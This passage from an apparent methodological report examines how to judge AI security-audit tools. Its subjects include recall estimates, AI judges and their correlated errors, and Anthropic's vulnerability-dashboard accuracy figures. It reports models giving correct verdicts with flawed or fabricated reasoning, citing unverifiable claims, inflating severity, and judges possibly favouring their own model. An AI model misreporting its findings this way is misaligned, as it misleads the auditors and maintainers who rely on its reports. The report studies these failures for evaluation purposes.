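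For inspections with at least four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a "jackknife" estimate, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Most of the evaluations covered in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* favour the same method. In its simplest form, the jackknife estimate for *k* inspectors is the number of different flaws found, plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one inspector found. If four auditors find 50 different flaws, including 16 that only one auditor found, the estimate is 50 + ¾ × 16, or 62. Many flaws found by only one auditor suggest that there are others nobody found. This research dealt with defects in general, so it is only indirect evidence about security flaws.

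Two runs of the same model are a particularly poor pair to compare. Suppose the program has 60 flaws, but the model can recognise only 40 of them. Each run finds 36, with 32 in common. The formula gives a total of about 40. The two runs have found 40 between them, so the search appears complete although 20 flaws remain. Models from different companies may also miss the same flaws if they learned from similar code.

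Methods that work differently make a better pair for this estimate. For example, Finifter and Wagner searched nine versions of a web application both by reading the source and by running an automatic tool that attacked it from outside (*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*). But very different methods can make the estimate too high, because if each mostly finds flaws that the other can't, the overlap will be small even when few flaws remain.

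*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version that a company can run itself. A code review team records the vulnerabilities it finds but leaves them in place, and the company then counts how many of them its testing team finds independently. The estimate is less useful if programmers change the code quickly, because they may add new flaws faster than anyone removes the old ones.

### How much human reviewers find

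Expert review misses flaws too, so a tool doesn't need to find every flaw to match it. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experience didn't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites this research as evidence that finding one vulnerability can take several reviewers, which may make manual review impractical.

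Prior knowledge strongly affects what reviewers find. In a later experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who had missed the vulnerability found it once the researchers warned them that it was there, but another 60 still couldn't. The tool's prompt often names the type of flaw to look for, so a fair comparison should give people the same hints.

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary developers, and professional auditors may well do better. But in the university network study, even the most productive of the ten professionals found only about a quarter of the flaws the group found in total, and their true recall was lower if the network had flaws that all ten missed.

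None of these human figures can be compared directly with the AI results. The developers in 2013 searched a whole application, while CREED received one function at a time, and DARPA's announcement gives no human score for the 63 planted flaws.

### The flaws that tools miss most

Tools have the most trouble with flaws that depend on an application's own rules. CREED found 9 of the 10 memory errors in its test and 30 of the 40 other flaws. Liu and Böhme also sorted the flaws by whether they fit a general pattern, such as untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation. CREED found 24 of the 29 that fit such a pattern and 15 of the 21 that did not. The simple prompt found 22 of the 29 and 12 of the 21.

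CREED would have needed specialist knowledge of the application to catch three of the cases it missed. One program let users share files that they weren't allowed to download. This broke a policy that didn't appear in the function, so a threat model might have helped.

GitHub's researchers had doubts about their own tool, which had to search whole repositories, so memory errors may be harder for tools than CREED's score suggests.

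Tools also miss flaws spread across several parts of a program. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that language models reason only shallowly about how functions affect each other and can overlook important code in a long prompt. The paper describes a flaw in ms-swift, a program for training AI models, which inserts a file location supplied by the user into a command. That command starts another process, which loads the file unsafely and can run an attacker's code. A tool that follows only direct calls between functions would not trace the file location past the command.

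Dong and colleagues found the flaw by starting from a similar one in another training program, LLaMA-Factory, and looking for the same mistake in other code. Across 20 projects, this approach turned up 31 possible flaws, of which 24 were real. An audit firm could do the same with each flaw it confirms, since a tool that missed a mistake in one place may have missed it elsewhere.

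## Checking the reasoning behind a finding, by hand and with a second AI

An AI tool can correctly flag a function as vulnerable but give the wrong reason. The auditor needs to know what the mistake actually was to look for it elsewhere.

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function as vulnerable but misidentified the flaw. A call to `strncpy`, which copies text, could read past the end of a block of memory. The model described that call as good practice and blamed a later call to `sprintf`, which writes text. A developer who followed this explanation would probably repair `sprintf` and leave the flaw in place. The severity rating could also be wrong, because writing past the end of a block is often more dangerous than reading past it. An auditor who checked only the verdict would also trust the tool more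 next time, perhaps when it called another faulty `strncpy` safe.

Clear writing makes these mistakes harder to notice. Ding and colleagues cite research in which readers preferred AI-generated explanations for their clarity and structure, even when the explanations were wrong.

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 published vulnerabilities and their patches, and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on flawed reasoning. GPT-5 assessed the reasoning by comparing each explanation with a human-checked description of the vulnerability's cause. Experts reviewed 400 of GPT-5's decisions and overturned 9% of those where it had marked an explanation wrong and 1.5% of those where it had marked one right. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the share with flawed reasoning is about 29%. The tested models range from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, so current ones may do better.

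### What experts found in newer models' explanations

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University for auditing such explanations. Before VERA was tested, two security experts read what four newer models wrote about 64 pairs of C functions. One function in each pair contained a use-after-free, a bug in which a program releases a block of memory and then uses it again. The other was the patched version.

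| | Verdicts correct | Flaw type correct | Patched version flagged | Both versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 46% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 74% | 58% |

(The paper's text says that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in its table is 58%.)

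Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would get about 50% of the verdicts right. The table implies that GPT-5.5 flagged only the vulnerable version in about 25% of pairs, and only the patched version in about 5%. Tossing a coin for each function would give 25% for both. The model was responding to the flaw to some extent, but it usually gave both versions the same verdict. It flagged about 44 of the 64 vulnerable functions but named the right type of flaw in only about 10.

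Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as published advisories, in 44% of its responses, and the experts judged 61% of those claims wrong. The other models almost never did so. Across the four models, 19% to 34% of responses made claims about other code or project conventions that nobody could verify from the excerpt. The paper's abstract states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but that figure isn't in the table.

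These results probably understate what a full audit tool can do, because the models had only excerpts of code and could not open other files or run anything. A use-after-free often depends on what other functions do with the memory, so the excerpt may not have contained enough information to identify it.

### VERA's structured record

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that removes an entry from a cache, slightly simplified here:

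```
entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
if (!e) return;
cache_remove(cache, key);      /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {          // nobody else is using e
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
}
audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
```

The last line uses `e->name` after the program may have freed it. The model correctly reported a use-after-free but put it in the wrong place. It relied on an outdated comment beside `cache_remove` and concluded that this call frees `e`, so it flagged the next line, which uses `e->refs`. But `cache_remove` only deletes the entry from an index. Moving the `e->refs` check above `cache_remove` would have dealt with the reported problem and left the real one. An AI judge that read the explanation was misled by the same comment.

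VERA has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the relevant variables and memory operations, then traces whether each block of memory is allocated or freed at each step of each path through the code. It ends with a decision on each type of flaw and a final verdict. VERA then runs eight checks on the record, most of them with ordinary code.

The researchers tested the checks by planting errors in records, for example by deleting a step or reversing the verdict. The ranges below cover five types of memory and resource flaw. For the checks done by a model, they also cover three judge models.

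| What VERA checks | Checked by | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The record lists the right variables and operations | Code | 53–68% |
| No claim relies on an unsupported assumption | Model | 20–100% |
| The trace uses only paths that the record declares | Code | 100% |
| No step is in code that can never run | Code | 44–91% |
| The trace skips no listed operation on a variable it follows | Code | 59–71% |
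| Each change of state matches the source code | Code | 100% |
| Two names for the same memory always have the same state | Model | 17–100% |
| The verdict follows from the trace | Mostly code | 100% |

In the cache example, a reviewer doing the first check would notice that the record leaves out both `free` calls and the use of `e->name` in the last line. In the second check, the reviewer would question the assumption about `cache_remove`, and in the sixth, they would find no code to support the claim that this call frees `e`.

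The researchers then ran VERA on records from six models, covering about 1,600 functions per model. Records with correct verdicts contained about as many errors as records with wrong ones. For example, the verdict did not follow from the trace in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of records with wrong ones.

But VERA's strictness limits what this shows. The paper's comparison with AI judges implies that VERA found at least one error in 91% or more of records, so a firm that discarded every finding with a flagged record would have few left. Some of the errors may be harmless, such as leaving out a variable unrelated to the flaw. So VERA is more useful for showing a reviewer which step to examine than for filtering findings. It covers only memory and resource flaws in C and C++, so it could not have checked the reasoning about Outline's permissions.

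### Checks a reviewer can do by hand

A reviewer can do the most useful of these checks without VERA. The tool should give a file and line for every claim in its explanation, and the reviewer should read the code at each one. Comments and function names are not evidence of what code does. In the cache example, reading `cache_remove` is enough to disprove the model's account. The reviewer should also search for operations the explanation leaves out, such as a second `free` on the same variable.

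Some claims will be about code the tool never read. In the Carnegie Mellon test, Claude Sonnet 5 called one Linux function safe because its callers always pass it a valid argument, by an "accepted kernel convention". That might be true, but the excerpt didn't show the callers. A reviewer should read them before accepting such a verdict.

Cited advisories are quick to look up, and even experts can get them wrong. Hu and colleagues criticise Claude Sonnet 5 for citing CVE-2019-6974 when it flagged the Linux function `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, because they say the advisory describes a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free. But *CVE-2019-6974 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), names that function and describes a reference-counting mistake that leads to a use-after-free. Their reason for rejecting the citation is therefore mistaken, though the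 citation could still be wrong if the test pair contains a different flaw in the same function. If the experts made similar mistakes about other claims, the 61% error rate is an overestimate.

A reviewer should check that the advisory names the same function and the same flaw, and that the code under review doesn't already contain the fix. A correct citation may also mean that the model remembered the flaw instead of finding it, which matters if the firm uses the result to estimate recall.

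Running the tool on the patched version shows whether it is responding to the flaw or to something that both versions contain. The reviewer should check whether the tool repeats the same finding, because it may have good reason to report a different flaw in the patched code. CREED, the tool by Liu and Böhme, caught the known flaw in 39 cases and still reported it after the repair in only six of them. This is much better than the Carnegie Mellon test's results, but the two studies used different flaws and models, and the Carnegie Mellon test compared verdicts instead of specific findings.

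A new finding has no patch yet, so the reviewer can write a small repair that removes only the cause the tool named, then run the tool again. If the tool still reports the same flaw for the same reason, it was probably responding to something other than that cause. The reviewer needs to run the tool several times on both the original and the repaired code, because a finding can disappear by chance. Even if the finding disappears every time after the repair, that is weaker evidence than an attack that works before the repair and fails after it.

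### Measuring an AI judge against experts

Checking every explanation by hand takes a long time, so testers often use an AI judge, a model that decides whether another model's finding is correct. They usually test the judge by having experts assess some of the same findings.

Liu and Böhme used GPT-5.4 to decide whether findings matched known flaws. Two PhD students in security independently assessed 50 random findings without seeing GPT-5.4's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with GPT-5.4 on 48 (96%). In both disagreements, GPT-5.4 had rejected a correct finding.

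Raw agreement of 96% is less impressive than it looks, because only about 13% of the 912 findings across the study's five methods matched a known flaw. A judge that rejected every finding would have agreed with the experts about 87% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this, as it did for the two people who labelled Xiong and Zhang's alerts. Liu and Böhme don't report a kappa or say how many of the 50 findings the experts accepted. If it was seven, which fits the overall share, the results would be:

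| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 5 | 2 |
| Experts reject | 0 | 43 |

The experts accept 14% of the findings and the judge accepts 10%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 1.4% of findings (0.14 × 0.10) and both would reject 77.4% (0.86 × 0.90), for a chance agreement of 78.8%:

```
kappa = (96 − 78.8) / (100 − 78.8) = 0.81
```

A judge that rejected all 50 findings would agree with the experts on 86% of them but have a kappa of 0.

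A kappa of 0.81 is good, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. To see that, testers can measure sensitivity, the share of correct findings that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of false findings that it rejects. In the example, the sensitivity is only 5/7, or 71%, while the specificity is 100%. Seven correct findings are too few to measure sensitivity well, so testers should include plenty of both correct and false findings. Lu and colleagues similarly had experts review 200 of GPT-5's acceptances and 200 of its rejections.

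### Why judges did so much worse in the VERA study

Hu and colleagues report that AI judges missed 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA detected. This is compatible with the 96% agreement in Liu and Böhme's study, because the judges had different tasks.

Liu and Böhme's judge had an answer key, made up of the published description of the flaw, the patch and the programmer's note about it, and only had to decide whether a finding described the same flaw. A finding can match the known flaw and still contain a false step. The judges in the VERA study had no key and had to find any error in an explanation, including missing steps. The judge models also differed, as the VERA study used GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, all older than GPT-5.4.

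The 87% is uncertain too. Hu and colleagues counted an error as missed if VERA found it and the judge did not, but no experts confirmed that VERA was right. The judges also read the models' ordinary prose, while VERA examined separate records that the models had filled in, so some of the errors may have been only in the records. The paper's table of agreement implies that the judges missed about 60% to 80% of the cases VERA flagged, depending on the judge. The 87% may be higher because it counts individual errors instead of whole explanations.

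GPT-4.1's results depended heavily on the prompt. It found missing steps in 10% of explanations when the researchers asked for an overall assessment, and in 76% when they gave it a list of error types to look for. Judges can also invent errors. Given a sound record about another Linux function, GPT-4.1 reported a false step that appeared in neither the record nor the code.

A client's code doesn't come with a list of its flaws, so an AI judge's good score on known flaws is weak evidence that it can check new findings. A firm should test its judge on findings from its own audits, using the same prompt and information the judge will have in practice.

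### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a firm knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate how many findings in a batch are real:

```
true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5 accepts 80% of a tool's findings. The share of findings that are real is (0.8 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.5 − 1), or about 67%. In a batch of 1,000, about 667 findings would be real and 333 false. The judge would accept 633 of the real ones and 167 of the false ones, for a total of 800. The formula works backwards from that total to the share that are real, but it doesn't show which of the 800 are false.

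*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. The judge in this example overstates a tool's precision when the true figure is below about 91% and understates it above that. It also makes tools look more alike. If 60% of one tool's findings were real and 80% of another's, the judge would accept 77% and 86%, reducing the gap from 20 percentage points to nine.

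Experts have to label a sample of findings to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and that sample adds uncertainty. With 200 labelled findings and 1,000 judged ones, the corrected estimate of 67% has a margin of error of about 12 points. If the 200 are a random sample of the batch, the experts' labels alone would give a margin of about 6.5 points, so the firm would do better to use those and ignore this judge. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

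*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another method, PPI++, which starts from the experts' result and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose the experts find that 66% of the findings in the sample are real, and the judge accepts 78% of the sample and 80% of the whole batch. The sample seems slightly worse than the batch, so the estimate rises by part of the two-point difference, perhaps to 67%. The method sizes this adjustment to reduce uncertainty. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can give biased results if the sample differs from the batch, for instance if the experts deliberately picked more false findings. The formula above avoids that problem as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

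The judge's sensitivity and specificity may not stay the same from one batch to the next. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to AI reviews of scientific papers, lists the assumption that they do as a limitation. A judge might recognise 95% of real SQL injections but only half of real permission flaws, so its sensitivity on one client's code wouldn't apply to another's. An impossible result can reveal the problem. If the judge in the example accepted only 45% of a batch, the formula would give −11%. With enough findings to rule out chance, that would mean its sensitivity, specificity or both were different on this batch.

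The correction also fails when the judge barely distinguishes real findings from false ones. The formula's denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in either rate can change the answer enormously. If the judge reports no cases at all, the formula can't recover what it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for failures in AI agents handling customer transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one batch it reported no failures at all.

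### Errors that judges share

Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The reference for each question was the majority answer of a hundred people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but unrelated errors would have reached about 94%.

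A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

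All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on less than one question. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is a useful but fallible sign that an answer is correct.

Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same family of models and 0.34 for judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

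None of these three studies tested security findings, but the VERA study suggests that the same problem exists there. Six models assessed the same 1,468 functions, about half of which were safe. All six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions and missed the same 37 vulnerabilities. If each model had independently flagged half of the safe functions, they would have all flagged only about 11 of the same ones. Some of the overlap must come from safe code that looks dangerous to any reader, but an auditor who treated six matching verdicts as independent would be wrong far more often than expected.

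### Whether a judge favours its own model's findings

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output. It could distort a comparison of tools even if the judge's average accuracy were known. Suppose two tools are equally good, with 60% of their findings real, and the judge accepts 95% of the real findings from both. If it accepts half of the false findings from the tool that uses its own model but only 30% of those from the other, it will accept 77% of the first tool's findings overall and 69% of the second's.

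An AI judge may give its own model's findings higher scores because it is biased or because those findings are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's scores for its own output with reference judgements of the same output. An audit firm can do this by having experts label findings from each tool, then measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each tool.

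The evidence from security is limited. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested whether a model rated a set of security measures more highly when the set was labelled with that model's name. On average, the labels didn't change the ratings. But the researchers changed only the labels, so the test can't rule out that a judge favours its own style of reasoning when there is no label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites research showing that judges also respond to an answer's length, tone and position in a list.

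As a precaution, Liu and Böhme used an OpenAI model to judge findings from tools that ran on Claude. This removes the most direct form of self-preference, but models from different companies can still make the same mistake. Removing the tools' names and shuffling their findings takes little effort and guards against some of the other biases.

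## Reading a published accuracy figure

An audit firm choosing a tool often has little to go on except the developer's own accuracy figure. Anthropic (2026) publishes enough detail to show how to judge one. Its dashboard tracks the vulnerabilities that Claude models have found in open-source software, from the first suspicion to the patch. These are the counts for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
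|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is 6,009 divided by 6,376. This is the precision of the findings the firms reviewed, under Anthropic's definition of a real finding.

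### What counts as true

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and "won't fix" findings. A duplicate is a flaw that somebody had already reported. A "won't fix" finding is a bug that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because it falls outside the project's threat model or is in code that attackers can't normally reach.

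Duplicate reports should be counted if the aim is to measure how well a model recognises flaws, although a maintainer learns nothing from the second report. It is harder to justify counting flaws outside the threat model, because an auditor would call them bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

The dashboard doesn't give the number of duplicates or "won't fix" findings, so outside readers can't remove them from the rate. If a tenth of the confirmed findings were duplicates and another tenth were "won't fix", about 75% of reviewed findings would be new and worth repairing. Anthropic itself describes the number of true positives as only one proxy for impact, and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

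Accuracy can be much lower for a narrower claim about the same findings. In Anthropic's results from May 2026, 90.6% of the 1,752 findings rated high or critical were real, but only 62.4% were both real and that severe. The second figure is the right one for judging a claim about how many severe vulnerabilities a tool found.

### Which findings the firms reviewed

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates by November. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed candidates were not a random sample. With 6,376 findings, chance alone would shift the rate by less than a percentage point, but a confidence interval doesn't correct for non-random selection.

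The other 31,590 candidates could be real more or less often, because Claude's most serious claims might be exaggerated more often or might rest on stronger evidence. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, so the rest may include many weak guesses. If 70% of the rest were real, the rate for all candidates would be 74%.

In May, Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 candidate findings Mythos Preview had rated high or critical would prove severe. It calculated this by applying the 62.4% rate from the reviewed ones to all 6,202. Reviewers had examined only 28% of them, so the estimate assumes that the other 72% would prove severe at the same rate. Reviewing about 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, would test that assumption.

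The November figures also combine several models, including Mythos Preview, other models of its class and other Claude models, so a firm can't assume that the 94.2% applies to the model it plans to use.

### Who decided

Six firms outside Anthropic reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. This is much better than having Claude judge its own findings, and a firm damages its reputation if it sends maintainers false reports. But Anthropic is the firms' client, and the dashboard doesn't show how often two firms would agree on the same finding. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may sometimes misjudge whether a finding is real.

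The published records also leave some doubt about how much the firms tested. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. An outside firm rated its severity as high, but the record lists it as not yet reproduced by running the code. That status comes from Anthropic's own analysis, so the firm may have reproduced the flaw separately.

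The firms make their decisions before the maintainers see the findings, and maintainers can reach very different conclusions. For example, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that five Mythos findings in curl yielded one confirmed vulnerability.

### What skipped review

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) to maintainers without a firm checking them first, including some to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. The dashboard warns that these reports may contain false positives. The firms had confirmed only the other 1,862, but a reader who saw 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities next to a rate of 94.2% might conclude that about 4,800 were real.

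The firms had also confirmed 4,147 findings that were not among those reports. Anthropic says limited capacity has so far kept it from reporting many confirmed bugs. Duplicates and flaws that already had a fix may account for some of the rest.

### How severe the flaws are

Claude, the outside firms and the maintainers can each rate a finding's severity. The dashboard has a table comparing Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. Each row is a rating by Claude, and each column is a rating by a firm.

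| | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude: high | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude: medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Claude: low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's and the firms' ratings match exactly in 88% of cases. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of them (96%) in those two categories, but they accepted only 170 of its 302 critical ratings (56%).

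The November table leaves out most of the findings that would lower its 96% figure, so that figure can't be compared directly with the equivalent one for real findings in May, which was 69% (1,094 of 1,587). By May, reviewers had downgraded 493 real findings from high or critical to medium or low, yet the November table contains only 57 such cases. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of what the company has reported or plans to report, and severe findings get priority for reporting. Unless the firms later reversed hundreds of ratings, most of the downgraded findings never entered the table.

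Maintainers' severity ratings are lower than Claude's. In September, Garrity looked at the ledger entries that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The dashboard's list of CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) allows a rough check. On 2 November it contained 95 records, of which 52 (55%) were labelled high or critical. The list doesn't show whose rating each label is. For the wolfSSL flaw above, which Claude and the firm both rated high, the label is the maintainer's "medium". If the list also uses the maintainer's rating for other flaws whenever one exists, it supports Garrity's figure.

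Claude's severity rating can differ widely from the public one, as it did for a flaw in Temporal, a program for running automated workflows. Temporal keeps different users' work in separate areas called namespaces, and the flaw let someone in one namespace delete workflows in another. Claude rated it critical, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), while the public record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), rates it low. An attacker needs permission to write in a namespace on the same cluster of machines and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows, which probably explains much of the difference. The dashboard now lists the flaw as low.

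Anthropic explains that maintainers often have rules for their own project that Claude can't see when it rates a flaw, so one maintainer may call a flaw critical where another would call it low. It adds that the firms take this context into account and therefore tend to give lower ratings than Claude. This only partly explains the Temporal case, because a model reading the code could have noticed that an attacker needed an account.

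In June, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, criticised Anthropic for leaving out the CVSS metrics. CVSS is a standard method that calculates a severity score from separate judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage an attack would do. With those judgements, a reader could tell whether Claude had overestimated the damage or overlooked an obstacle to the attack. Garrity also suspects that Claude received a generic instruction to rate severity instead of a careful one written by a specialist, but outsiders can't check this because the ledger gives a rating without the reasons behind it.

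Maintainers' ratings aren't a perfect reference answer either. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may want to play down its flaws. A client deciding what to repair first should still give the maintainers' ratings more weight than Claude's, and should check any large disagreement.

### Whether withdrawn entries were false positives

By September the ledger had 2,736 entries. Maintainers had fixed 202 of the flaws, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries and marked two as duplicates. Garrity argued that the true positive rate, then 91.4%, was in doubt because more entries had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed.

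Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if the flaw was already known, or if an edit to the details produced a new entry, so a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false positive. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries had been false positives that the firms had wrongly confirmed, removing them from November's 6,009 would lower the rate only from 94.2% to 90.4%. Anthropic may have withdrawn more entries since September, but some of the withdrawn entries will have been direct reports, which the rate doesn't cover.

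Duplicates were a bigger problem than the two marked in September suggested. The total number of reports to maintainers fell between the October and November updates because Anthropic discovered that many reported findings duplicated others of its own and stopped counting them. Some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same flaw twice. These duplicates differ from the ones counted as true, where somebody else had already reported the flaw or it was otherwise known.

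Garrity also found totals that didn't match, such as 421 patched findings on the dashboard when the ledger showed 202. Some differences are expected because Anthropic lists a finding's identifiers only after its disclosure window closes. That doesn't explain why one of its lists contained 70 CVE records and another 82. The mismatches suggest poor bookkeeping, which is a reason to distrust small changes in the totals, but they aren't evidence that the reported flaws aren't real.

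The security writer Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026): almost none of the flaws had been patched, and Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is reasonable because attackers could use them. Even after a patch, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

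In the meantime, the ledger shows a hash of each finding's text. When Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash can't show that the finding is true or that the firms' decisions were sound. Anthropic could answer more of Schneier's objection by publishing the 367 findings that the firms rejected, with the firms' reasons. If the firms were right to reject them, those findings would be of little use to an attacker.

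### Whether few patches mean few real flaws

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to maintainers and knew of patches for 97 of them (6%), according to a message by Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (12%).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally have before publication, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked the company to slow down. The company also said that businesses using Claude on their own code had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, without waiting for volunteers.

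The first reason no longer applies to the reports sent by May. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for those 1,596 findings, 61% of the findings would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Removing duplicates from the 1,596 would lower that percentage somewhat. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from unannounced patches, overloaded maintainers, flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, or false reports.

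A substantial share of the unpatched reports could be false, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without a firm's review. But the patch rate was a poor estimate of accuracy in May and still is. In May it would have suggested that only 6% of the findings were real, but there have been 532 further patches since then, some of them for later reports.

Maintainers also fix severe flaws first. In May, Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports were of high or critical severity, and 75 of those (14%) had been patched. Of the other 1,066 reports, 22 (2%) had been patched. Accuracy could explain part of this difference, because a firm had checked a larger share of the severe findings.

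A fairer test would use only projects that respond quickly. The developers of wolfSSL fix a reported flaw in 36 hours on average, and the Mythos findings led to eight CVE records there. If a report to a project like that still has no patch after two months, the developers probably rejected it or considered it unimportant. The share of reports patched in such projects would therefore be much closer to the share worth fixing.

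Companies that fix their own software also provide some indirect evidence. In June, large and well-known organisations published around 1,500 high and critical CVE records, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos's release, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Several of them were using Mythos through Project Glasswing. It would be surprising if so many companies had published severe flaws in their own products that weren't real, though the timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the increase.

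Developers sometimes patch a flaw before they receive the report, so a patch isn't always evidence that the report was useful. Temporal's developers released their patch on 15 April, more than three weeks before Anthropic sent them its report on 8 May. Garrity counted 18 published findings that were patched before the report. There may be more, because other researchers can find the same flaws while Anthropic's candidates wait for review. All of these findings could count as true positives, so the accuracy rate could stay high while the reports became less useful.

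### How many of these flaws attackers use

Few of the flaws found with AI have been seen in real attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI help, 14 of which (1.3%) had confirmed attacks. Project Glasswing accounted for 126 published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws, an SQL injection in the publishing program Ghost.

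Garrity compares the 1.3% with 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general. The comparison is rough, because the 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, including flaws published earlier, divided by the number published in that period. At that rate, about two of the 126 Glasswing flaws would have been exploited, so finding only one exploited is unsurprising.

These figures help in deciding what to repair first, but they don't measure accuracy. Attackers ignore most real vulnerabilities, and a prompt patch may prevent the attack that would have shown a flaw to be dangerous. Evidence of an attack also often appears long after publication. Garrity concludes that claims about AI-found vulnerabilities have so far exceeded the evidence and that the effect has been real but modest. That is a reasonable reading of the attacks recorded by mid-2026, but attackers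 may do more as strong models become easier to obtain.

### What a published figure should state

A buyer should be able to find the following next to any published accuracy figure:

- The model and version, the dates of the search and the kinds of software searched, with separate results for each model.
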